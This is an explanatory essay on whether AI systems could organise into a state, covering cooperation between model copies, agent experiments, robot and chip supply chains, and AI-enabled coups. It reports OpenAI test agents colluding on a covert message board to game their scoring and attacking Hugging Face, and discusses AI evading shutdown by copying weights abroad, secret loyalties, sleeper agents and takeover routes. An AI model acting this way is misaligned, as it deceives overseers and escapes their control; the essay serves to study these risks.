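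Goldstein's next step is mutual protection, in which AI systems would raise money for police forces to protect ordinary AI systems from rogue humans and rogue AI agents. These forces might grow until they could resist an attack by a small state. The AI systems could then tax their members and use force against those who refused to pay. The sociologist Charles Tilly similarly compared European states to protection rackets that had grown large enough to tax whole populations, but the rulers he described started out with land and weapons. The move from voting to policing is the biggest jump in Goldstein's sequence, because agents can vote by exchanging messages, while a force that could hold off an army has to defend buildings and power lines.

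### Corporations, civil war and human founders

Goldstein also describes routes that skip some of these steps. Very large AI corporations might rival states if they controlled enough resources and consistently protected the interests of AI systems. A company would suit this purpose because it can already own property, sign contracts and give orders to its staff. However, its shareholders would normally have a legal right to overrule its managers.

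Another route is civil war. Goldstein points out that civil wars now account for most wars and most war casualties. He suspects that in the most likely future, existing states enslave AI systems, which would give the systems a strong reason to rebel. AI systems and humans would then resemble two ethnic groups in one country. Scattered groups of AI agents could disrupt the government through guerrilla war without a central command. Goldstein is most concerned about states with weak political institutions, which are more prone to civil war. Winning a civil war in one of these states could give AI systems a state of their own, and later wars could be between states.

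This route is difficult because weak states usually have unreliable electricity and few large data centres. AI rebels would probably have to run on computers in other countries, where stronger governments could switch them off.

Finally, humans might set up a democratic AI government to make war less likely. People would then write the first constitution, so AI systems would not have to create political unity on their own.

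Goldstein accepts that human decisions will influence which route AI systems take. The table gives estimates of how much each step depends on human permission, assuming people still own the machines.

| Step or route | What people control | Could it happen without permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Which instances keep running | Yes, until the operator replaces the strikers |
| Public goods | Bank accounts, contracts, rented computers | On a small scale |
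| Voting | Channels between agents | Yes, but members could ignore the result |
| Mutual protection | Data centres, electricity, weapons | Perhaps against hackers, but not against a state |
| Taxation | Payment systems, and everything that protection needs | Only if protection already worked |
| AI corporations | Company law, licences, shareholders' votes | No |
| Civil war | The machines the rebels run on | Yes, but for how long depends on who holds the machines |
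| Government founded by humans | The constitution and the first resources | No |

The steps that need the least permission also give AI systems the least power. Agents could already hold a vote if they could communicate with one another, but the result would matter only if they had money or force to back it.

### Why copies might cooperate easily

Instances of one model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. This could make cooperation easy. Copies have the same language, knowledge and habits of thought, so one can predict how another will read a message by considering how it would read the message itself. People who found a company or a rebel army spend years building that kind of understanding.

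Copies might also be able to rely on each other's choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever a stranger chooses, a player scores more by defecting. But an exact copy with the same information will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, and a player who realises this has a reason to cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument in the 1980s. Philosophers still dispute it, because neither player's choice causes the other's. The argument also weakens quickly in practice, since two copies rarely have identical information and language models usually pick their words partly at random.

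Most importantly, copies might share goals. If training gave every copy the same aim for the world, each would count another's success as its own, and all of them would contribute to a common project whenever the group gained. Shared weights do not guarantee this, because copies that each want the highest score for themselves would still compete for anything scarce. Cooperation comes easily only if each copy's goal is about the world rather than itself.

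### Why copies and rivals might conflict

Even copies with friendly dispositions can end up on opposite sides. A bank and its borrower might use the same model to negotiate a loan, with one copy instructed to raise the interest rate and the other to lower it. Separate memories and further training by different owners can make a group of copies more useful, but can also lead them to disagree about what to do. Trust between copies is difficult too, because a message that appears to come from another copy may be from a person or a different model.

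Models from rival developers have less in common, since their weights and training differ and their makers compete for the same customers. Goldstein argues that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to want more resources and autonomy. This could give the systems a common cause against people who limit both, but it also gives them a reason to fight each other over the same resources.

Rivals can still combine against someone else. In 1900 eight powers, including Britain, France, Russia, Germany and Japan, sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising. In 1914 most of them went to war with one another. AI systems with different makers might compete hard and still cooperate against a government that threatened all of them. This would be an alliance, and it might break up soon after the threat passed.

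### Conventions and taxes in experiments

Experiments have tested a few of these ideas on a small scale. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of the same model play a naming game. In each interaction, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents could remember their last five interactions. The instructions did not mention a wider group, and the rewards depended only on matching the current partner.

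Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter. Three of the four models tested did so within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. When the choice was between two letters, agents that showed no preference on their first move developed one as a group, which would not have shown up in tests of individual agents. The preference arose from how the agents reacted to different histories of success and failure.

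The researchers then planted agents that always used a rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Among the models, it ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2 (16 agents out of 24). Groups running Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the weaker of two letters without any pressure. The models formed these conventions easily, but a society would struggle to maintain a constitution if one persistent member could change its conventions.

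The naming game also leaves out the hardest part of politics, which is getting people to follow rules that everyone can gain by breaking, such as paying a tax. A shared letter is more like a rule about which side of the road to drive on, which nobody gains by breaking once most people follow it. Ashery and colleagues used only one model in each group and left mixed groups for later research, so their results offer some support for the idea that copies agree easily but don't show whether rivals would.

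The company Altera tried something closer to a tax in *Project Sid* (2024). It put language-model agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. A constitution required 25 citizen agents to put about 20 per cent of their possessions into a community chest at each tax season, which came every two minutes. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxation, and another turned the citizens' comments into amendments and managed a vote on them. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and the law could change halfway through.

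The agents paid roughly 20 per cent under the original law. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, they voted to cut the rate to 5–10 per cent and then paid about 9 per cent. When the researchers ignored the vote and kept the original law, payments did not fall. This suggests the agents were responding to the law and not just to the campaign, although there were only four runs of each version.

Altera's agents also divided up work. In groups of 30, agents with the same personality and the same instruction to build an efficient village became farmers, miners, guards and so on, and mostly stayed in those roles. They failed to specialise when the researchers removed the software that helped them track one another's intentions. In a larger run with 500 agents, 20 priests spread a joke religion from town to town and were still gaining converts after two hours. But Altera counted an agent as a convert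 if it used words such as "Spaghetti Monster", and using those words is only weak evidence of belief.

The researchers supplied the constitution, the voting system and the agent that ran the elections. Altera acknowledges that its agents could not show how democracy or money might arise from scratch, because the models had learned from human writing, and that the agents lacked strong drives such as survival. They may have been playing the part of good citizens, with little to lose by paying tax. The experiment shows that agents could work within a ready-made institution for 20 minutes, but not that they would create one or defend it when doing so went against their own interests.

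### A social network of two million agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has far more members than any of these experiments. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) reported over two million registered agents and looked for signs that they influenced one another.

The researchers used software to represent the meaning of each post as a list of numbers, so that they could measure how similar two posts were. Agents didn't move towards the subjects that had earned them the most votes any more than they would have if the votes had been random. On average, an agent's 20 posts after commenting on another agent's post were also no more similar to that post than its 20 posts before the comment.

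The site had no lasting leaders. Each day, fewer than ten agents stood out in the network of replies, and they were different agents on different days. When the researchers posted questions asking who the influential users were, the agents did not agree and invented some of the references they gave.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments on Moltbook, and finds many of the statistical patterns that researchers see in human online communities. This is compatible with the earlier study's result, because a website can have these patterns even if its members never change one another's minds. The paper counts only about 185,000 active agents, so most registered accounts probably did very little. It also describes a continuing debate about how many posts humans influenced, so it is risky to treat the site as a pure sample of AI behaviour.

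Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to produce a society, and their data support that. But the tests measured what agents wrote about, and an agent could join a strike or sign a contract without changing the subjects it writes about. Moltbook's members also had no shared task, budget or opponent, so they had little reason to organise. By September the most popular threads were mostly technical discussions of bugs, memory limits and permissions, according to The Indian Express's *What a group of AI agents talked about*. The same article describes 14 agents with different owners who chatted online while their owners had dinner in New York. The organiser limited the chat to 30 minutes and banned links, and some agents misunderstood the opening question.

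### The July 2026 incident

The strongest evidence that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale comes from a cybersecurity test that OpenAI started in July 2026 with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

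Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand times. Many had received impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. They hoped the attack would reveal how the scoring worked. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent soon took part.

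The agents developed a division of labour without human direction. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Agents that took on its projects often passed parts of the work to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traced back to this coordinator. Other coordinators directed the attack itself.

The agents also invented rules for making decisions. They named "owners" for shared work and used the words "hold" and "veto" to stop one another from interfering. In one case an owner disappeared along with a file that its team needed. Only the owner was allowed to replace the file, so a hesitant teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced it. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent asked for consent before emailing an outside researcher and dropped the plan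 when a peer vetoed it on ethical grounds.

At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then proceeded. Agents ignored holds and overwrote one another's work. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages by 13 July. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

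The agents were surprisingly generous. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. METR saw no clear free-riding, as one would expect if the agents counted benefits to the group as their own. But many of the sacrifices were small, since recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left or believed they had already ruined their chances. One agent with a large budget gave in after others pressured it, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

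The agents probably cooperated more out of common interest than generosity. METR used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. METR had little time to check these labels. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

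The incident fits the argument that copies cooperate easily. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, identifies an unreleased OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context, and suggested that similar models working on similar tasks might already share that context. But the agents also had the same developer and faced the same problem, so nobody can tell how much their similar weights contributed. Models from rival companies might also have cooperated if they had faced the same impossible test. At least one other group of agents, probably separate, left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki while sharing answers to their tasks,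 according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Those agents identified themselves as OpenAI's.

The July group had an easier problem than a government does. A trick that fooled the scoring would have helped every agent without taking anything from the others, so they never had to decide who should receive less. Governments make such decisions all the time and need some way to deal with those who lose out. In the cases METR describes, the agents enforced their rules with reminders, complaints and pressure. These worked fairly well among agents that wanted the same thing, but might not be enough to collect a tax from agents that did not want to pay.

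The group was also more fragile than a state, which can survive the death of its ministers because other people take over their offices. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs. Activity had fallen sharply by the end of the next day.

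A few of its practices did outlast the agents that started them. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that agent became the main coordinator. After 13 July, a new set of agents found the board and began to sign their messages as the earlier ones had. Written records could therefore give AI groups some continuity even when their members last only a few days. Lasting institutions would also have to survive changes of model, and AI companies now release new models every few months. A new model could read its predecessor's rules and still not follow them.

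## Could AI systems do without human labour and human-owned industry?

Even if AI systems could agree on laws and taxes, they would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Material independence, the third of the five requirements, is about how long they could keep running and growing if people stopped supplying these things.

The extreme case is a self-sufficient AI population, a set of AI systems, with all the chips, power stations and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, the researcher whose estimates Karnofsky adapted to count AI copies, described it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She thought one might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Cotra debated this forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee gave it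 less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, but he accepted Cotra's guess that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems.

Major states are not self-sufficient either. The United States buys most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, and Japan imports nearly all its oil. They can tolerate this dependence because they have stockpiles, other suppliers and ways to retaliate against an embargo. An AI civilisation could also trade for what it lacked, so it would not have to meet Cotra's full definition. But it would start out far more dependent on others than any state is.

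### From power stations to quartz mines

AI systems need an uninterrupted supply of electricity. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that a server with eight AI chips uses about 12 kilowatts. At that rate, the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in May 2026 would use about 30 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. The true figure is probably lower, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the chips also need constant cooling.

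Chips are the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. A leading chip factory, or fab, costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an analysis by an engineer who develops AI tools for a Samsung fab in the United States. A fab needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits. These machines weigh 180 tonnes, cost about $300 million each and come from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands. AI chips also need very fast memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. The chain extends further up to the suppliers of lenses, gases and silicon wafers, and to the mines that produce high-purity quartz.

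The table gives rough estimates of how long AI systems could run if people withdrew each kind of support.

| What people supply | How long AI systems could run without it |
|---|---|
| Electricity from the grid | Minutes on batteries, days on stored diesel |
| Working cooling systems | Minutes |
| Repairs to servers and buildings | Weeks or months, with falling capacity |
| New chips and memory | Several years, with little growth |
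| Chipmaking machines, materials and mines | Several years, because they affect only the supply of new chips |

The most urgent needs are also the simplest to meet. A group of AI systems with its own solar farm, batteries, spare chips and a few competent repair robots might survive for years without a chip factory. Cotra notes that it could even grow for a while by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. To grow further, it would need new chips and the entire supply chain for making them, starting with mining.

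The Samsung engineer doubts that AI could speed up this chain by much. The analysis assumes that AI can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. World capacity for the most advanced chips is growing by about 14 per cent a year, and the engineer estimates that such AI would raise this rate to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. A batch of wafers can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and many defects appear only in full production. AI could analyse each batch faster but would still have to wait for the next one. The engineer calls the estimate a guess, but it draws on more than three years of work in fabs.

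Leading fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair, so replacing the technicians with robots would add little to output. But it would make fabs much less dependent on people, because a fab that nobody can repair soon stops. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

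Cotra expects AI systems to learn much of this in advance, because companies would profit from training them to do it, and to work out the rest by trial and error. The profit motive is strong in fabs, where AI companies already want more chips than manufacturers can make. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, pointed out that it is weaker for the thousands of small suppliers further up the chain. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take over those jobs, so her forecast depends heavily on them.

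### Work that needs hands

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder estimates how much work would still need a body if AI could do every job that people can do remotely. He imagines an economy that mainly makes machines, materials, energy and more robots, and so needs few waiters or lawyers. He breaks its jobs down into tasks using O*NET, a US database of occupations. He estimates that more than half of the work would either disappear or need no body. Another 6 per cent is operating cranes, vehicles and other machines, and 8 per cent is reading instruments or inspecting things. The remaining third needs movement and hands.

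Factory jobs account for half of this manual work. They are the easiest to automate because engineers can arrange a factory to suit its machines. Outdoor work such as construction makes up 32 per cent, and maintenance and repair 18 per cent. Binder is least confident about jobs that people do by touch, such as fastening a connector behind a panel, and about routing cables, which bend unpredictably. He guesses that today's hardware could not do a few per cent of tasks, even with AGI controlling it. He did not assess the construction tasks one by one, and for repair work he relied partly on videos of robots controlled by a person.

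*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

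The fast growth in humanoid robots is a poor guide to the future, because most of them can do little useful work and buyers want them mainly for research or marketing. But robots' skills are improving. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published household tasks that he thought were beyond current systems, and within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers. Holson then set harder tasks, which no robot has yet done.

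Lee is more worried about durability. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is useful only if something can keep repairing it. He also points to a company whose delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago but are still uncommon, and he cannot fully explain why.

Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became good enough to replace most manual workers at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Their estimate leaves out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production later.

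Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI systems still need. If a few thousand were enough, AI systems could rely on a small group of paid, willing or coerced helpers who wore cameras and earpieces and followed instructions. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher because the last 1 per cent of a job often has to happen in a particular place. If a machine breaks at a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine to fix it. If he is right, AI systems would need the cooperation of whole societies for a long time, and a secret group of helpers would not be enough.

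### The Industrial Explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how AI might move from directing human workers to running industry without them. They expect this to happen in three stages, each with faster growth than the last.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human labourers. A person with no training could do skilled manual work by following step-by-step instructions, and people who had lost office jobs to AI could move to factories and building sites. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Binder similarly argues that if automation cut the labour needed for each construction project to a tenth, the existing workforce could build ten times as much. But tenfold growth would also require far more tools, materials and electricity, which better instructions do not supply. At this stage, AI systems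 would have great influence over the economy but would still depend on workers, who could refuse to follow orders.

In the second stage, robots replace human labourers, and factories make the parts for more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar argue that, with current physical technology, this infrastructure could copy itself about once a year. A robot could earn back its price much faster. One that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would do so in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. But a new robot also needs a factory to work in, steel to work on and a power station to supply it, all of which take longer to produce.

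Binder's Part 1 estimates this longer cycle from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The tables cover about 400 US industries, including the mines and machine shops that finished products depend on. He finds that with today's production methods, free use of robots and all output reinvested, the economy could double every nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. This estimate allows for construction delays and poorer ores.

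The first doubling would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and makes mostly consumer goods and services. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Oil would also run short. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

The third stage depends on machines too small to see, which would build things atom by atom and copy themselves. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of about a week. The best reason to think this possible is that some bacteria can copy themselves from common materials in less than an hour. But bacteria do not make chips or aircraft, and nobody has built a machine that works like a bacterium. Growth at this rate would also soon use up its raw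 materials, since a kilogram of machines that doubled every week would weigh about 4.5 trillion tonnes after a year.

The evidence gets weaker with each stage. People already follow instructions from software, and industry data support the one-year figure if robots can do all the work, but the weekly figure is conjecture about a technology that does not exist. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

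### Doubling times and missing parts

A simple formula shows where a doubling time of about a year comes from. Suppose that a plant and its robots make output equal to their own value in T years, and that the owners reinvest a share s of that output. The plant then grows at a rate of s ÷ T per year, and

doubling time = 0.69 × T ÷ s

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If T is one year and the owners reinvest 70 per cent:

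0.69 × 1 ÷ 0.7 = 0.99 years

The formula leaves out wear. If a tenth of the plant wears out each year, the growth rate falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and doubling takes about 14 months. The formula also holds only if the plant makes everything it needs.

The supply of high-precision reducers could limit how fast humanoid production grows. These gears let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and Denain and Rivière estimate that each humanoid needs six of a type called planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. If humanoid production started at 16,000 a year and doubled annually, it would reach that limit after five years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the supply of reducers, however many robots were available to assemble humanoids.

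Reducers are fairly easy to make, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise by 10 to 30 times if demand soared. Advanced chips would be a tighter limit. Suppose an automated economy needs a fixed number of chips per unit of output and has to buy them from a human industry that grows by 14 per cent a year. Once it was buying every chip it could get, its output would double only every 5.3 years. Even at the Samsung engineer's highest growth estimate, 18.2 per cent, doubling would take a little over four years.

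The limit might not apply at first. An AI economy that began with 5 per cent of the world's advanced chips could double four times by outbidding other buyers. Better software would also get more work out of each chip. When a reader suggested that chips might be the main bottleneck, Binder replied that they are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend much more on them, but added that he had not examined the question in detail. A shortage of even cheap parts can halt production, as chip shortages did at car plants around the world in 2021.

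Human labour can limit growth in the same way. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". In their model, automation raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040 because people still do some essential work slowly. They warn that their numbers are very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* shows in a theoretical model that the bottleneck disappears once machines can do every step of a task.

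Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a few remaining human tasks would not slow growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could all move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is a good reply to economists who expect slow growth, at least if those workers can learn the job and want it. But it offers little help to AI systems that want independence, because the people doing the last task could halt the other 19 by stopping work.

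### Using human industry first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that AI could become dangerous without first building a civilisation. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a very capable AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better. It could run on existing computers, use existing robots to build better robot factories, and use DNA synthesis laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. It would become self-sufficient only at the end of this process. They point out that an AI would start with the industrial civilisation that humans had to build from nothing.

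This argument gives good reason to think AI could do serious harm without owning a chip factory. Armies have often lived off captured supplies, and cybercriminals do not make the computers they use. The argument is less convincing as an account of how AI systems would become a lasting power.

If a million AI researchers designed a much better battery, someone would still have to build prototypes, find suppliers, test it for safety, persuade regulators and sell it. Each step would take time and involve people who could refuse, and competitors would lobby against the battery. The researchers could raise money by selling the design or borrowing against future profits, but the money would help only if suppliers were willing to deal with them.

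Customers would matter less once the factories could supply one another. A commenter on Binder's Part 1 compares an automated economy to a game in which a player builds factories on an alien planet and can keep expanding whether or not the native creatures buy anything. The comparison works for a system that already makes all its own inputs. Until then, AI systems would have to earn, borrow or steal whatever they could not make.

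Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would need neither customers nor permission, because it could seize machines or trick people into helping. This reply is more convincing the further the AI's abilities exceed people's. They have in mind a system that could find new ways to rearrange matter, and such a system might need only a few laboratories for a short time. Systems with roughly human abilities, which Goldstein's analysis of war considers, would need far more equipment for far longer, so the equipment's owners would have more chances to notice and take it back. The comparison with early humans also leaves out that nobody else owned the tools those humans needed or was trying to stop them.

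People may build much of this industry voluntarily. Binder expects enormous profits from automated factories, and thinks that if one country banned them, another would welcome them. AI systems would then not need to seize or hide anything to get factories that run without human workers. But people would still own those factories, have legal rights to the output, and probably have some way to shut them down.

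### Data centres as territory

Data centres would be the closest thing an AI civilisation had to a homeland, and they are hard to defend. At 12 kilowatts per server, a one-gigawatt site holds about 83,000 servers, so 30 such sites could hold all the AI computing power that Epoch AI counted. The chips are currently spread over many more sites, but AI companies have been building very large ones. These sites cannot move, and their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are easy to see in satellite images. They are also inside human states, whose governments could cut off their electricity at a substation without using military force. Replacing the large transformers there could take years if they were destroyed.

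The software is much easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in a little over two hours. A government that destroyed a data centre therefore could not be sure it had destroyed the model, and a stored copy could start running again years later. In this respect, AI systems would be much harder to wipe out than a human population.

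If a group of AI systems lost a one-gigawatt data centre and copied its models to 1,000 rented servers, it would keep its knowledge but lose about 99 per cent of its computing capacity. It might still be a dangerous group of hackers, but it could no longer do the work of a large country. To stay a great power during a war, it would have to keep most of its data centres running.

A group of AI systems could spread its instances over many small sites in different countries, so that no single government could shut them all down. This would work fairly well for agents that mostly work separately, but less well for training new models, which usually requires many chips with very fast connections between them. The group would therefore probably improve more slowly. It could also rely on a friendly state's army and air defences. Other governments would then have to consider that attacking the group's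 data centre would mean attacking the host state, but the host could demand obedience in return.

The work the data centres do might give the AI systems some protection. If banks, hospitals and the electricity grid relied on the same data centres, a country that shut them down would hurt itself. That could make a government hesitate even if the AI systems had no weapons, but only until it found another way to run those services.

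## Who would hold the power, the AI systems or the people who own them?

Factories that ran without workers would make AI systems less dependent on people, but would also make the factories' owners less dependent on other people. The same 50 million instances could serve an elected government, a company's shareholders, a dictator or themselves, and outsiders might not be able to tell which for years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the danger of an AI takeover from the danger that people who control AI far smarter than humans will use it to seize power. Only an AI takeover would create an AI civilisation, but power that people held through AI could later pass to the AI systems.

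Researchers describe four main routes to power on this scale. A small group could use AI to seize a state. A company could grow until it rivalled one. People could gradually lose influence without anyone seizing power. Or misaligned systems could take power for themselves.

### Seizing a state with AI

Even dictators need soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, any of whom can refuse to obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could end this dependence. A few people, or even one, could then take over a country, including an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

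The report identifies three risk factors. First, an AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. For example, a head of state might insist during a crisis that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. If developers trained the robots to follow both the law and the leader, without settling which came first, some robots would obey illegal orders. Second, AI systems could be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company could tell its research systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones, until secretly loyal systems controlled an army's drones. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

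People have often limited what leaders can do by refusing to carry out their orders. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, and both the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than comply. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry helped force Nixon to resign. Davidson and colleagues also point to whistleblowers in companies and to soldiers who refuse to join coups.

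A simple calculation shows how AI could weaken this check. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of warning the authorities. The chance that nobody warns them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

If the plotters instead use 1,000 robots that run the same model and all react identically, a 1 per cent chance that the model warns someone leaves the plot a 99 per cent chance of staying secret. The example exaggerates the contrast, because soldiers influence one another and copies of a model do not always behave alike. Identical behaviour could also protect a government, since a model that reliably refused to join coups would refuse in every robot. The risk of a coup would therefore depend heavily on who trained the model and who could check their work.

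Plotters would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force because AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped with the coup.

There are some early signs of these risks. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears. Davidson and colleagues call these models a proof of concept, but say that today's deceptive models are basic and easy to detect. They also say that secretly giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty would currently be very difficult. Access to the best models is also concentrated. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions.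 Rising costs could further reduce the number of leading developers, although theft and cheap imitation could increase it.

The main objection to this argument is that much would have to change first. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Loyal AI systems also matter most once governments and armies rely on them. An army of robot soldiers is a long way off, since most humanoid robots can still do little useful work. Even without robots, though, a head of state could use AI for propaganda, surveillance and finding loopholes in the constitution. According to the report, countermeasures could make the risk very low, although a powerful leader could remove many of them. These countermeasures include testing models for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no one person commands enough of it to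 stage a coup.

A successful coup would give the plotters land, power stations and an army, which AI systems would otherwise struggle to obtain. The resulting state might be a great power with hardly any people in its government, but humans would still control it.

### Companies as rivals to states

The English East India Company is the best-known company to have become something like a state. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, its force of about 3,000 defeated the Bengal ruler's much larger army, largely because the company had made a secret deal with one of his commanders. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring areas, which helped pay for more soldiers. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of roughly 200,000, most of them Indian, and dominated much of the subcontinent.

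Britain could still overrule the East India Company. The company needed Parliament to renew its charter, and in 1773 it needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy. Parliament used such occasions to tighten its control and later ended the company's trading monopolies. In 1857 many of the company's own Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown. An AI company with a robot army would have less reason to fear such a rebellion, unless the robots were misaligned.

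*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) says that AI developers are beginning to "rival sovereign states" in political, economic and technical power. The largest developers still have far less money than great powers. In 2026 their annual revenues were in the tens of billions of dollars, while the United States had an economy of about $30 trillion and a military budget of close to $1 trillion. The table compares a developer that earns $100 billion a year with the bottom of Lind's range for great powers.

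| Measure | Developer with $100 billion in revenue | Bottom of Lind's range |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or GDP, as % of US GDP | 0.3 | 17 |
| Military spending, as % of US military spending | 10, if all its revenue went on arms | 23 |

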